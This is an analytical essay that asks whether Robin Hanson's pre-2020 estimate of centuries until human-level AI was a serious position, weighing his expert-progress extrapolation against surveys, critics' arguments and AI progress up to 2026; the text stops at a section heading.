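# Was Robin Hanson's Forecast of Centuries to Human-Level AI a Serious Position Before 2020?

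## What was being forecast, and what counts as a serious position

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Researchers have published such estimates since the 1950s, and the dates have ranged from a few years ahead to a few thousand years. The economist Robin Hanson's estimate was toward the long end. In *AI Progress Estimate*, an August 2012 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he judged that the field probably had "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries" before it reached human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can do. He extrapolated from what a few experts told him about past progress in their own subfields. His estimate depended on their answers being typical and on progress continuing at its current rate.

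Hanson assumed that such machines would come eventually. He had earlier debated the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly they would arrive, and in *When Is "Soon"?* he recalled that the two "agreed that machine intelligence is coming and will matter lots". His estimate had not changed much by the end of the decade. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he still expected AI to take at least a century and perhaps several. Bergal (2019), one of the two interviewers, remarked that this was much longer than the 50 years AI researchers tend to give. Whether such a long estimate was a serious position before 2020 depends on who else held it, what reasons they gave, and how their opponents treated it.

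### Hanson and the groups around him

Hanson did AI research from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA's Ames center, and presented a paper at the field's main international conference in 1991. He later became an economist at George Mason University. The university's page *Robin D. Hanson* describes him as a pioneer of prediction markets, in which people bet on the answer to a question and the price serves as a forecast.

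Academic AI researchers are by far the largest group whose views matter here. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at just two machine-learning conferences in one year. Most such researchers do not write about timelines, so surveys are the main evidence of what they think.

The other groups are small and closely connected. Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 as a group blog on human rationality, with Yudkowsky and Hanson as its main contributors. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky's posts became the starting material for a new community site, LessWrong, in February 2009, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Readers of the two sites formed much of what is now called the rationalist movement. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),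 a nonprofit focused on the risks of advanced AI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study large questions about the future of civilization. AI became a primary topic there around 2011, according to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). MIRI and FHI each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts in 2014 to answer decision-relevant questions about the future of AI, and the AI Impacts wiki describes the project as part of MIRI. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025) brought larger sums. In May 2016, its Holden Karnofsky announced plans to make AI risk a major priority in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced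 Artificial Intelligence*.

Hanson was part of this circle. He helped start the blog from which LessWrong grew, and he was a research associate of FHI until it closed in 2024. So his opponents knew his view, and where they did not answer it, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Because these groups overlap, replies from MIRI and AI Impacts are also not independent assessments.

### Reading a timeline as a distribution

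Most careful forecasters spread their belief over many years, and they usually record it as a cumulative curve, which gives the probability that the event will have happened by each date. Grace and her coauthors asked each respondent for three points on such a curve and fitted a smooth curve to them. Some respondents gave the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave the chance that the event would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. The two forms are logically equivalent, but respondents answered them differently, which is a reason not to rely on small differences between surveys.

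The median date is the year at which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose that in 2015 a forecaster gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2040, a 50% chance by 2100, and a 20% chance of arriving after 2200 or never. The remaining 30% falls between 2100 and 2200. Her median is only 85 years away, and a journalist would write that she predicts AI this century. But if she spreads that 30% evenly, she also gives about a 45% chance that AI takes more than a hundred years. A survey that collects only the 50% year does not measure the tail, which is the late part of the curve.

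Other ways of summarizing the same belief give different results. She has no mean date, because she gives some probability to "never". Her mode, the single most likely year, falls between 2040 and 2100, where her probability per year is highest. These figures are easy to confuse. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with newer medians and so misreported how far its views had moved.

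A long median also doesn't determine the chance that AI will arrive soon. In the 2019 interview, Hanson gave the example of an average wait of two centuries. If AI might appear all at once in any year, the chance is 1 in 200 each year, or nearly 10% over twenty years. If progress comes in many small steps instead, the wait might be two centuries give or take a tenth, and the chance within twenty years is close to zero. Hanson thought the truth was nearer to the second case. He also thought that almost everyone accepted that the median could be long, and that those who disagreed with him were worried about "an early surprise".

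### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that AI is "centuries away" may mean that the median date is more than a century ahead, which is a very long timeline. Hanson's estimate is of this kind because he said "probably". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson went much further in a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, saying that "a few thousand years" seemed more reasonable to him than a few decades (quoted in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?*, 2013).

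A weaker claim is that a wait of centuries deserves substantial probability. Bostrom made it in *Superintelligence* (2014) when he discussed surveys in which the median respondent gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2075. A 10% chance of no such AI by 2075, or even by 2100, seemed too low to him. LessWrong readers discussed the passage in *Superintelligence reading group 2*. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the 2013 MIRI article and later reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy, also gave long waits some weight. His 70% interval in 2016 was roughly 10 to 120 years. If he split the other 30% evenly between the two tails, he put about 15% on a wait of more than 120 years. Neither statement implies a median beyond a century.

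The claim that nobody can give a date for human-level AI does not by itself support long timelines, because AI could arrive early as well as late. Karnofsky held that the only defensible position was "one of very high uncertainty", and argued that the chance of an early arrival was too large to ignore. In his MIRI article, Muehlhauser put numbers on this uncertainty, writing that nobody should be 70% confident that AI is less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it is more than 100 years away. Taken literally, this rule still allows a forecaster to put 60% on more than a century. Hanson's forecast might also satisfy it, since he put no number on his "probably".

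Some well-known remarks are hard to classify. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, said that AI might turn evil in hundreds of years, or maybe thousands, and added "I don't know". His wording suggests that he was declining to give a date, but he used the remark as a reason not to work on the problem now, and that conclusion follows only if early dates are improbable.

### The events behind the dates

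Forecasters have also predicted dates for different milestones. AI Impacts (2014) set out several meanings of "human-level AI" alone. The main survey term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), has two current definitions, one from Vincent Müller and Bostrom's 2014 survey and another, harder to meet, from the 2017 paper by Grace and her coauthors.

| Event | Whose wording | What machines must be able to do | Cost |
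|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | AI Impacts | Roughly everything a human can do | Varies with the user of the term |
| HLMI, easier version | Müller and Bostrom | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | Unstated |
| HLMI, harder version | Grace and colleagues | Every task, unaided and better than human workers | Below that of human workers |
| Full automation of labor | Grace and colleagues | Every occupation, better than human workers | Below that of human workers |
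| Transformative AI | Karnofsky | Bring about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger | No general condition |

Changing the definition from "most professions" to "every task" makes the date later, because it then depends on the last skill machines master. By the time they match people at that skill, they will probably be far better than people at most others. A machine that does a person's work at any price could also come years before one that does it at a person's wage, but AI Impacts' *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* observes that people often imagine the two arriving together. When Muehlhauser tried to set a precise threshold for HLMI, he allowed a machine to cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker it matched. He warned that published forecasts might concern "radically different things".

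A change in wording that should make no difference can move a forecast past 100 years. In the survey by Grace and her coauthors, the combined forecast reached 50% after 45 years for HLMI and after 122 years for full automation of labor. Slow adoption does not explain the gap, since the second question was only about when machines *could be built* to do every occupation. The same research community therefore has a fairly ordinary timeline or a very long one, depending on which question its members answer.

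At the other end, Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be mostly less restrictive than HLMI. A system that only read the scientific literature and designed experiments might qualify, if it sped up research enough. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone likewise describe transformative AI, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), as not requiring human-level cognitive abilities. It would still have to change the world enormously. Open Philanthropy later explained that most readers took the definition too lightly, and that it meant a greater change in human well-being and power than the Black Death or the two world wars had caused. Because transformative AI need not be human-level, Karnofsky could give it at least a 10% chance within 20 years and, in the same post, find it plausible that certain other forms of advanced AI were hundreds or thousands of years off. His 10%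 and Hanson's century are forecasts of different events, so they should not be treated as rival dates.

Whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular scanned human brain, could produce a machine with human abilities before anyone had worked out how to program them. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world of such emulations, but his 2012 estimate extrapolated from progress in ordinary AI research and did not cover emulation.

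Forecasts also depend on conditions that people tend to leave out when quoting them. Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) states that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Hanson assumed a constant rate of progress, so a critic who expected the field to speed up could accept his arithmetic and still reject his date.

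### Three tests of seriousness

To distinguish a serious position from a stray remark, we can ask whether people held it, whether they argued for it, and whether others considered it.

For the view to count as *held*, a fair share of some definable group must have had a median forecast more than a century away. No fixed percentage makes a view respectable, but one person in fifty would justify a different verdict from one in four. Headline survey figures do not show this share. Grace and her coauthors averaged all the respondents' probability curves, and an average that reaches 50% in 45 years could come from people who agree or from two groups with very different forecasts. Published predictions are a poor substitute, since people who expect little to happen for a long time rarely write books about it. In a rough comparison in the LessWrong reading group, surveys gave dates up to 23 years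 later than public statements by similar people.

An *argued* view comes with published reasons and data that others can check. The same standard has to apply to short timelines, and hardly anyone did well by it. Muehlhauser found in 2016 that virtually no forecaster had explained an estimate in enough detail for a critic to find the number they disagreed about. When he changed someone's mind about one part of their reasoning, their overall date rarely moved, and he suspected that the same might be true of his own. Ng's remark does badly by this standard, because Karnofsky looked for systematic arguments behind it and could not identify any.

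Opponents *weighed* a view if they answered it or if it affected their plans or spending. Timelines matter for planning because, as Muehlhauser reasoned in a MIRI article, people could turn to other priorities for now if they were confident that AI was thousands of years away. Karnofsky's case for funding relied on the chance of transformative AI within 20 years and required no particular median forecast, so a grant for AI-safety research does not show that the funder had rejected Hanson's estimate. Hanson objected to the timing of the work, and compared building up a field of AI safety now to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. A reply to that argument, or a budget that visibly allowed for his long timelines, would count as weighing his view. Hanson complained in 2019 that people worried about AI risk engaged too little with their critics, but he was a party to the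 dispute, so the written record is better evidence.

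## Hanson's estimate from experts' reports of past progress

Hanson's estimate grew out of the summer 2012 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), where he presented a paper. Specialists in probability had created UAI to have somewhere to publish, because mainstream AI had little room for their work. When Hanson spoke on probability at the main AI conference in 1991, a questioner asked how his work could be AI "since it uses math". The mathematical approach had prevailed by 2012, and the talks at UAI led him to ask how far the field had come in 21 years.

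The demonstration that impressed Hanson most was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges looked at 2,247 video-sentence pairs and judged that 26.7% of the sentences were true of the video and 7.9% described something worth mentioning. Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive" for such a hard problem.

He guessed that in twenty years AI had covered 5–10% of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability, at least in the probability-related areas he knew best. He had noticed no acceleration, and he thought the field had slowed down over thirty years, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning had been such a large advance. A few other people at UAI with twenty years' experience roughly agreed with him. He wrote that it would be useful to ask senior experts in other areas too, and for the next five years he did so at conferences, workshops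 and private events, and added their answers to his post.

Hanson called his method an outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases instead of from the details of the case at hand. The method is appealing because experts can report on the past twenty years from experience, while forecasting human-level AI requires them to imagine inventions that nobody has made yet. But to say what share of the distance to human ability the field has covered, they still need some idea of how much remains. Their answers therefore still include a guess about the future, though it is harder to see.

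In October 2013 Hanson added the condition that people judge their field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. In hindsight, one can always define a field around whatever happened to work, and it will then show fast progress.

### The answers and what they imply

Suppose that a field has covered a share f of the distance in n years and keeps up the same pace. The whole distance then takes n/f years, and n of those have already passed, so:

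years remaining = n/f − n

With n = 20, an answer of 5% gives 400 − 20 = 380 years, and 10% gives 200 − 20 = 180 years. The table applies the formula to every answer Hanson collected that fits his question, counting from the year of the answer.

| Year | Respondent | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few UAI attendees | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | None noticed | 180–380 |
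| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticed | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticed | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | No answer | 0 |
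| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping and manipulation | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | No answer | 0 |
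| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | No answer | Over 3,980 |

Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, also replied but did not estimate a share. He told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. He said machines had far surpassed people at finding a fact or a page that matches a query, but still had far to go on "deeper question answering."

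The median of the fifteen answers is 5%. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson concluded that at past rates half of the subfields would reach human level in about two to four centuries. These figures are n/f for 10% and 5%, without subtracting the twenty years already past. He reasoned that a broadly capable AI would take even longer, because it would probably need human-level ability in most subfields.

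The answers are less precise than the dates calculated from them. Five of the fifteen are exactly 5% and three are exactly 10%, figures people often give when they mean "a little", yet the choice between them changes the estimated date by 200 years. Respondents also seem to have had different ideas of what human level meant. Constraint satisfaction is the search for a solution that meets many conditions at once, as in drawing up a timetable. Faltings and Kautz both said that machines had been at or past human level at it twenty years before. Rossi, an expert in what looks like nearly the same subject, said that it had come 10% of the way. She may have been thinking of everything a person does when reasoning about constraints, including working out what they are, while Faltings and Kautz were thinking of solving a problem that someone has already written down. Cardie's and Kautz's answers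 about language also differed by a factor of two.

### How much depends on a constant rate

The formula assumes a constant rate of progress. Suppose instead that the yearly rate doubles every ten years, and already did so during the twenty years the expert remembers. A field that covered 5% of the distance in those twenty years would have covered about 1.7% in the first decade and 3.3% in the second. The next four decades would add 6.7%, 13.3%, 26.7% and 53.3%. The total would reach 100% after about 39 more years, compared with 380 under the constant-rate formula.

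Much milder acceleration also has a large effect:

| Yearly rate doubles every | Progress in the second remembered decade, compared with the first | Years remaining after an answer of 5% | Years remaining after an answer of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Equal | 380 | 180 |
| 50 years | 15% more | 124 | 83 |
| 35 years | 22% more | 100 | 69 |
| 20 years | 41% more | 68 | 49 |
| 10 years | Twice as much | 39 | 30 |

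If the pace doubles every 50 years, as in the 50-year row, an expert who answers 5% has seen her field cover about 2.3% of the distance in the first decade and 2.7% in the second. Nobody could notice such a small difference, so she would honestly report no acceleration. Yet that acceleration cuts the wait from 380 years to 124. An answer of 5% supports a very long timeline only if the pace doubles no faster than about once every 35 years, and a report of "no noticeable acceleration" is too imprecise to establish that.

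Slowing down has an equally strong effect in the other direction. If the rate of progress halves every twenty years, a field that has covered 5% of the distance over the past twenty years will only ever cover another 5%. Much of the forecast therefore depends on whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, and Hanson's respondents told him least about this. Six of the fifteen answers didn't address it, three described a steady pace, four a faster one and two a slower one.

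None of the respondents who answered in 2012 or 2013 mentioned acceleration, and all four who did answered between 2014 and 2016. Kelley, Kautz and Legault each placed the change within the previous two to five years, when neural networks were becoming the main method in much of AI. The summary at the top of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) still lists only one respondent who had observed acceleration. That was true of the answers up to the end of 2014, but the table further down the page now lists four.

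### The same question in a larger survey

In 2016 AI Impacts put a version of Hanson's question to machine-learning researchers, in the same survey from which Grace and colleagues took their direct forecasts. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest, said how many years they had worked in it, and estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. So n was the number of years each respondent had worked in the area instead of a fixed twenty years.

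In 2020, AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the constant-rate formula to both sets of answers. It assumed that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield reached human level, and counted the years from 2020.

| Group | Answers | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's informal sample | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, 20 or more years in the field | 8 | 142 |
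| 2016 survey, 10 or more years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |

The formula gives the figure of 372 for a 5% answer from 2012, which is 380 years less the eight that had passed. The figure of 36 equals the median direct forecast in one version of the survey's question. Hanson had used this method to argue that AI was centuries away, but it gave an ordinary timeline when someone applied it to a larger group.

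Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of fields. Hanson had asked about fields as people saw them twenty years earlier to keep successful fields from skewing the result, but many respondents in 2016 named such fields, including "machine learning" and "deep learning". AI Impacts found a median of 32 years for these broad answers and 44 for narrower ones such as robotics, so the choice of fields explains only a small part of the gap. The survey also missed some of Hanson's fields, including analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, so researchers at machine-learning conferences were the wrong people to ask if human-level AI needs progress in those fields.

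The experts' experience makes a bigger difference. Hanson suggested in an email to AI Impacts in February 2020 that his sample might give longer times because everyone in it had at least twenty years in their field. When AI Impacts limited the 2016 answers to people with that much experience, the median rose from 36 years to 142. Hanson's own result went from ten times as long as the survey's to about two and a half times as long. This supports Hanson, though it comes from eight people.

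AI Impacts offered two explanations for the difference between veterans and newcomers. Most of the progress may have happened recently, so that newcomers had seen only the fast part while veterans averaged it with slow decades. Or newcomers may overestimate the significance of the progress they have seen. The newcomers' shorter estimates would be the better guide if the recent pace was going to last, and the veterans' longer ones would be if it was a temporary burst like earlier ones in AI.

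The newcomers' reports of acceleration are weak evidence for a trend over decades. Of all respondents to this part of the survey, 67% said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, against 44% of those in Hanson's sample who gave a view on the trend. But the median career in the survey was only six years, according to Grace and colleagues, so for a typical respondent "the second half" meant roughly the three years from 2013 to 2016.

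We can also work backwards from the medians to the shares that people must have reported. To get a wait of 24 years from 2020, a newcomer with four to six years in the field would have to answer between 12% and 18%. To get 142 years, a veteran with twenty to thirty years would have to answer between 12% and 17%. The two ranges are almost the same, though the calculation is rough because it treats the median person in each group as having a typical career. If both groups were right about the same fields, hardly anything could have happened before about 2010. The other possibility is that people answer "ten or fifteen percent" whatever period they have in mind. In that case the extrapolated date mostly measures the respondent's length of service, and we can't learn much about AI from either the 24 years or the 142.

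Direct forecasts give some reason to suspect the second possibility. Grace and colleagues found that researchers' seniority did not predict when they expected high-level machine intelligence. If veterans believed that their fields had well over a century to go at a steady pace, they would probably have given later dates, as a group, than junior researchers. They may have expected the pace to pick up, or they may never have connected the two questions.

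Hanson did not treat the extrapolation as his own median either. He put his median for human-level AI at roughly 2150 in a later contribution to the magazine feature *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. This was still a very long timeline, but it was more than two centuries earlier than the date AI Impacts had derived from his survey. He also gave a different reason for it, writing that very little of the world economy's spending went to AI and that this share was rising very slowly.

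### Whom Hanson asked

The most obvious weakness of Hanson's data is that he collected it from people he happened to meet. Muehlhauser set it aside for this reason in his 2016 review of the evidence. He thought most surveys of the subject had at least one of three flaws: their participants were mostly not AI scientists, were mainly researchers and enthusiasts of human-level AI, or were not chosen by objective criteria. One of his two examples of the last flaw was "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". The only survey that met his standards was the one Müller and Bostrom had sent to the hundred most cited living AI researchers.

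In *Book Review*, a long discussion of *The Age of Em*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016) called Hanson's choice of sample an isolated demand for rigor, meaning a strict standard of evidence that someone applies only to conclusions he dislikes. Hanson knew of published surveys in which researchers generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years, but he preferred his informal conversations. For whole-brain emulation, the technology he favored, he accepted "roughly a century or so" on the word of a few enthusiastic futurists. As far as Alexander could tell, he had not asked any neuroscientists.

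The charge is fair about emulation, but it leaves out Hanson's reason for asking a different question about AI. Published surveys collected forecasts, and he wanted reports about the past. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, discussed the dispute in *AGI Timelines* (2016). He wrote that careful sampling is one of the main things that separates science from wishful thinking, but that forecasters also make large errors when they ignore the outside view. After revisiting the advice of forecasting experts such as Philip Tetlock to see which matters more, he decided that this was the wrong question because good forecasters combine several approaches. He concluded that people should be glad to have both kinds of survey and should want more.

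McCluskey questioned a different step, Hanson's use of the median subfield as his guide. The median makes sense if a subfield is a group of tasks that an AI must master, such as vision or language, because a slow subfield then delays the whole project. It makes much less sense if a subfield is a strategy for building intelligence, because one strategy that works can make the others obsolete. Knowledge representation could stay at 10% forever without delaying human-level AI if machines no longer needed hand-built representations. Hanson's list contains both kinds of subfield, and McCluskey thought it somewhat plausible that the median was informative because both kinds gave fairly similar results.

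Alexander also argued that progress should speed up. A later economy would be bigger, have better supporting technology and spend more on AI research, so even if the last twenty years had brought only 5–10%, the next twenty should bring more. Hanson had replied to this in the book by arguing that research progress usually grows much more slowly than funding. Alexander found that the study cited for this was about crop yields and government spending on agricultural research. McCluskey pointed out that elsewhere in the book Hanson also cites a study of total research spending in 30 countries. Neither study is about AI. Even with diminishing returns, progress accelerates if spending grows fast enough, and by the arithmetic above, a slight acceleration would bring the date within a century.

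Hanson replied to the review in *Alexander on Age of Em* but did not address this point. He said the likelihood of his scenario was one of the matters on which the book claimed less expertise, and he spent most of his reply on whether a world of emulations would be worth having. McCluskey gave Hanson about a 15% chance of being basically right about when AI other than emulations would arrive, given the book's assumptions about emulations. That is well short of agreement, but much higher than the chance one would give a position one didn't take seriously.

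### The argument from growing computation

In 2021 Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, criticized the extrapolation in another way. He accepted the figure of 372 years for the sake of argument and asked what else would have to continue for that long. During the twenty years in which experts saw 5% progress, the computation available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. "The same rate of progress" therefore assumes that computation keeps growing a thousandfold every twenty years. Over 372 years, or 18.6 such periods, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁵⁶.

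His more careful version treats prices and budgets separately. If the price of computation falls tenfold every 7.7 years, the same amount of money buys about 10⁴⁸ times as much after 372 years. If spending rises with the world economy at 3.5% a year, it grows by a factor of about 10⁵ over the same period. GPT-3, which Xu took as the frontier, required about 10²³ FLOP, or arithmetic operations, to train. The largest training run at the end of the period would then use about 10⁷⁶ FLOP.

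This number is far more than all the computation one could attribute to the evolution of animals and people, and more than conventional computers could have performed with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth. Xu argued that since evolution did produce human intelligence, building it cannot require so much computation, and something must be wrong with the extrapolation. The 142-year figure from the survey's veterans implies less computation, about 10⁴³ FLOP, but he still considered that extremely high.

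Xu's explanation was that people's sense of progress is a poor match for inputs that grow exponentially. A dollar growing at 10% a year takes about 241 years to become ten billion dollars. After 217 years it has reached one billion, a tenth of the goal, and an observer who extrapolates in a straight line will expect the rest to take almost two thousand more years, when it will take only 24. Xu sees something similar in the history of life. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time evolution needed to produce us, yet few people would say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities had come 99% of the way, or even 90%.

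One can reply that computation may not be the bottleneck. If researchers lack the ideas, even unlimited computation would not give them human-level AI, and the growth of hardware during those twenty years merely coincided with slow progress in understanding. The 10⁷⁶ operations would then be a by-product of the long wait, not a measure of what intelligence requires. This position is coherent but awkward for Hanson, because in *The Age of Em* he observed that algorithms had improved at about the same rate as hardware had become cheaper, and inferred that better hardware had made the better algorithms possible. McCluskey gave that inference less than a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, computation also drives progress in ideas, and Xu's argument applies in full.

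Hanson could also have replied that computation will stop growing long before it reaches such figures, and that AI progress will then slow down. The book does predict a slowdown in hardware. This reply would keep the long timeline but abandon the constant rate of progress that the estimate assumed. It also wouldn't explain why machines should need so much more computation than evolution did.

Open Philanthropy paid for Xu's work, which came with a note that it did not represent the funder's views. Hanson received a draft for comment and did not respond. Xu's version of the argument is strong against the figure of 372 years but weaker against Hanson's own estimate of "at least a century", which requires far less growth.

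### Where the fields stand in late 2026

Enough time has passed to check some of the answers. At a constant rate, Mitchell's field of analogical reasoning would have moved from 5% of the way in 2012 to 8.5% in 2026. By the same calculation, Cardie's answer for natural language processing becomes 33%, Kautz's becomes 15%, Legault's for robotics becomes 7.5%, and Dollar's for grasping becomes less than 1.6%. Nobody can measure these distances, and a machine that scores 90% on a test has not necessarily covered 90% of the way. But we can still use test scores to judge whether percentages this low are believable.

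For language, they are not. In 2014, Norvig gave deeper question answering as his example of an unsolved problem. By early 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, language models surpassed people with PhDs at answering known scientific questions. The usual translation tests had also become too easy by then. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026), a paper on translating an Amazonian language, lists the reports of the field's annual contest, and the 2025 report is subtitled "Time to stop evaluating on easy test sets". The 2024 subtitle described machine translation as "not solved yet".

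Some of the distance to human-level language processing remains. *NiuTrans.LMT* (2025) reports that translation systems still have trouble with whole documents, where each sentence has to fit the ones before it. They can also get single sentences wrong. One model was given a Chinese sentence about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were, and its translation described mice that had never had diabetes but had been given it. A human translator would be unlikely to leave that error in. But even if language processing has come only 80% of the way, it would have covered 60% of the distance in the thirteen years since Cardie's answer, at more than four times the yearly pace she reported. Her 20% may have been accurate, but if the rate of progress doubles every ten years, that figure implies human-level language processing in 2033.

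The way translation improved also bears on McCluskey's point about subfields. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 contest that used the same method for all 23 translation directions. Large language models produced a pool of translations for each passage, and language models then compared them in pairs to pick the best. A general technique has taken over work that once belonged to specialists, as one would expect if some subfields are strategies that a better strategy can replace.

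Analogical reasoning shows the same thing over a shorter time. In one classic test, the solver is told that abc changes to abd and must say what pqr should change to. To check that the solver understands the rule and hasn't just memorized the alphabet, researchers scramble the alphabet and ask again. Mitchell and Martha Lewis ran such tests on language models in 2024. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that people did significantly better than every model, and that the models got markedly worse when the alphabet was scrambled. Two years later that weakness had largely gone. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026), Long, Xu and Parhi gave five models 1,200 problems in a scrambled alphabet. The best model, GPT-5.4 set to reason at length, solved 99.17% at one spacing of the letters and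 97.33% at the other.

Letter strings are a small part of what Mitchell's field set out to explain. In tests with analogies between whole stories, larger models did better than smaller ones, but by less as the stories got longer. Even so, it is hard to see how a field that stood at 8.5% could produce a system that makes almost no mistakes on one of its standard problems.

Hanson's numbers hold up best in robotics, though robotic grasping has improved a great deal since Dollar put his field's progress at less than 1%. The robot hand in *Why Look at It at All?* (2026) works without a camera, guided by fingertip force and its sensing of its own joints. It grasped 18 test objects, including a wine glass and a block of foam, with 98.3% success. Success rates are lower on a wider range of objects. The system in *AdaDexGrasp* (2026) succeeded with 90% of familiar objects and 81% of objects from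 unfamiliar categories, where success meant holding the object for three seconds after lifting it.

But Dollar's subject also included manipulation, and using an object is harder than holding it. *Dexterous Point Policy* (2026) describes a method that learns from watching people. With it, a robot hand completed 81.7% of its attempts to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but only 63.9% of those that involved manipulation or tools. The failures came mostly from imprecise aim and too little force, and seldom from misunderstanding the task. A person with a healthy hand hardly ever fails at these tasks because of poor aim or weak force.

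The gap is even wider outside the laboratory. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), the best-documented long trials in homes still use simple grippers instead of hands. One such robot succeeded 81% of the time on 109 tasks in ten homes, and later systems reached about 90% in places they had not seen before. Food-service companies typically want more than 95% reliability before they commit, but a two-armed system that assembled meals reached only 75% after 26 hours of training. Legault's 7.5% looks too low for machines that can do this much, but a household robot that fails one task in ten is a long way from human level. Dollar told Hanson in 2014 that his field had barely started and that it was speeding up, and the second part of that answer was the better guide.

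## Hanson's arguments from the history of innovation

Hanson had used experts' reports of past progress to estimate a long average wait for human-level AI, and by 2019 he also had a general case that it was unlikely to arrive much sooner. In his interview with AI Impacts, he argued that impressive demonstrations are weak evidence that AI is near, and that innovation consists mostly of small steps. He thought that a technology that needs many small steps arrives close to its expected date, and that intelligence has too many parts for one discovery to complete it.

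### Demonstrations in earlier booms

Hanson counted AI booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, besides the one under way in 2019. In each, he said, people mainly pointed to demonstrations of things machines could not do before. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post defending the premise of *The Age of Em*, he wrote that he remembered earlier demos that were just as impressive for their time.

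He therefore wanted to know whether a new success departed further from earlier progress than past successes had. AlphaGo, which had beaten the best human Go players, was a larger jump than steady progress would produce, but Hanson thought computing had seen similar jumps over the previous seventy years. He also recalled an analysis that found AlphaGo ahead of the trend over time but on trend for the computing power it used.

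That analysis supports Hanson's forecast less than it seems to. If ability follows computing power, progress speeds up whenever researchers add computing power faster. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the two men's predictions, put the doubling time of the computation spent on machine-learning runs at six months between 2012 and 2020. That is sixteen doublings in eight years, or growth by a factor of about 65,000. Ability could keep following computing power exactly, and human-level AI could still arrive decades before someone extrapolating from past progress per year would expect it.

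The record of booms is also short, and every boom before the one that produces human-level AI must end without it. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a few trials, gives (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. With no successes in three booms, the current boom has a 1/5, or 20%, chance. Hanson would consider that much too high, while someone sure that AI is near would consider it much too low. The rule also treats all booms as equally promising, which is the point in dispute. This part of his case depends almost entirely on choosing past booms as the comparison.

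### Citations, locomotives and the size of steps

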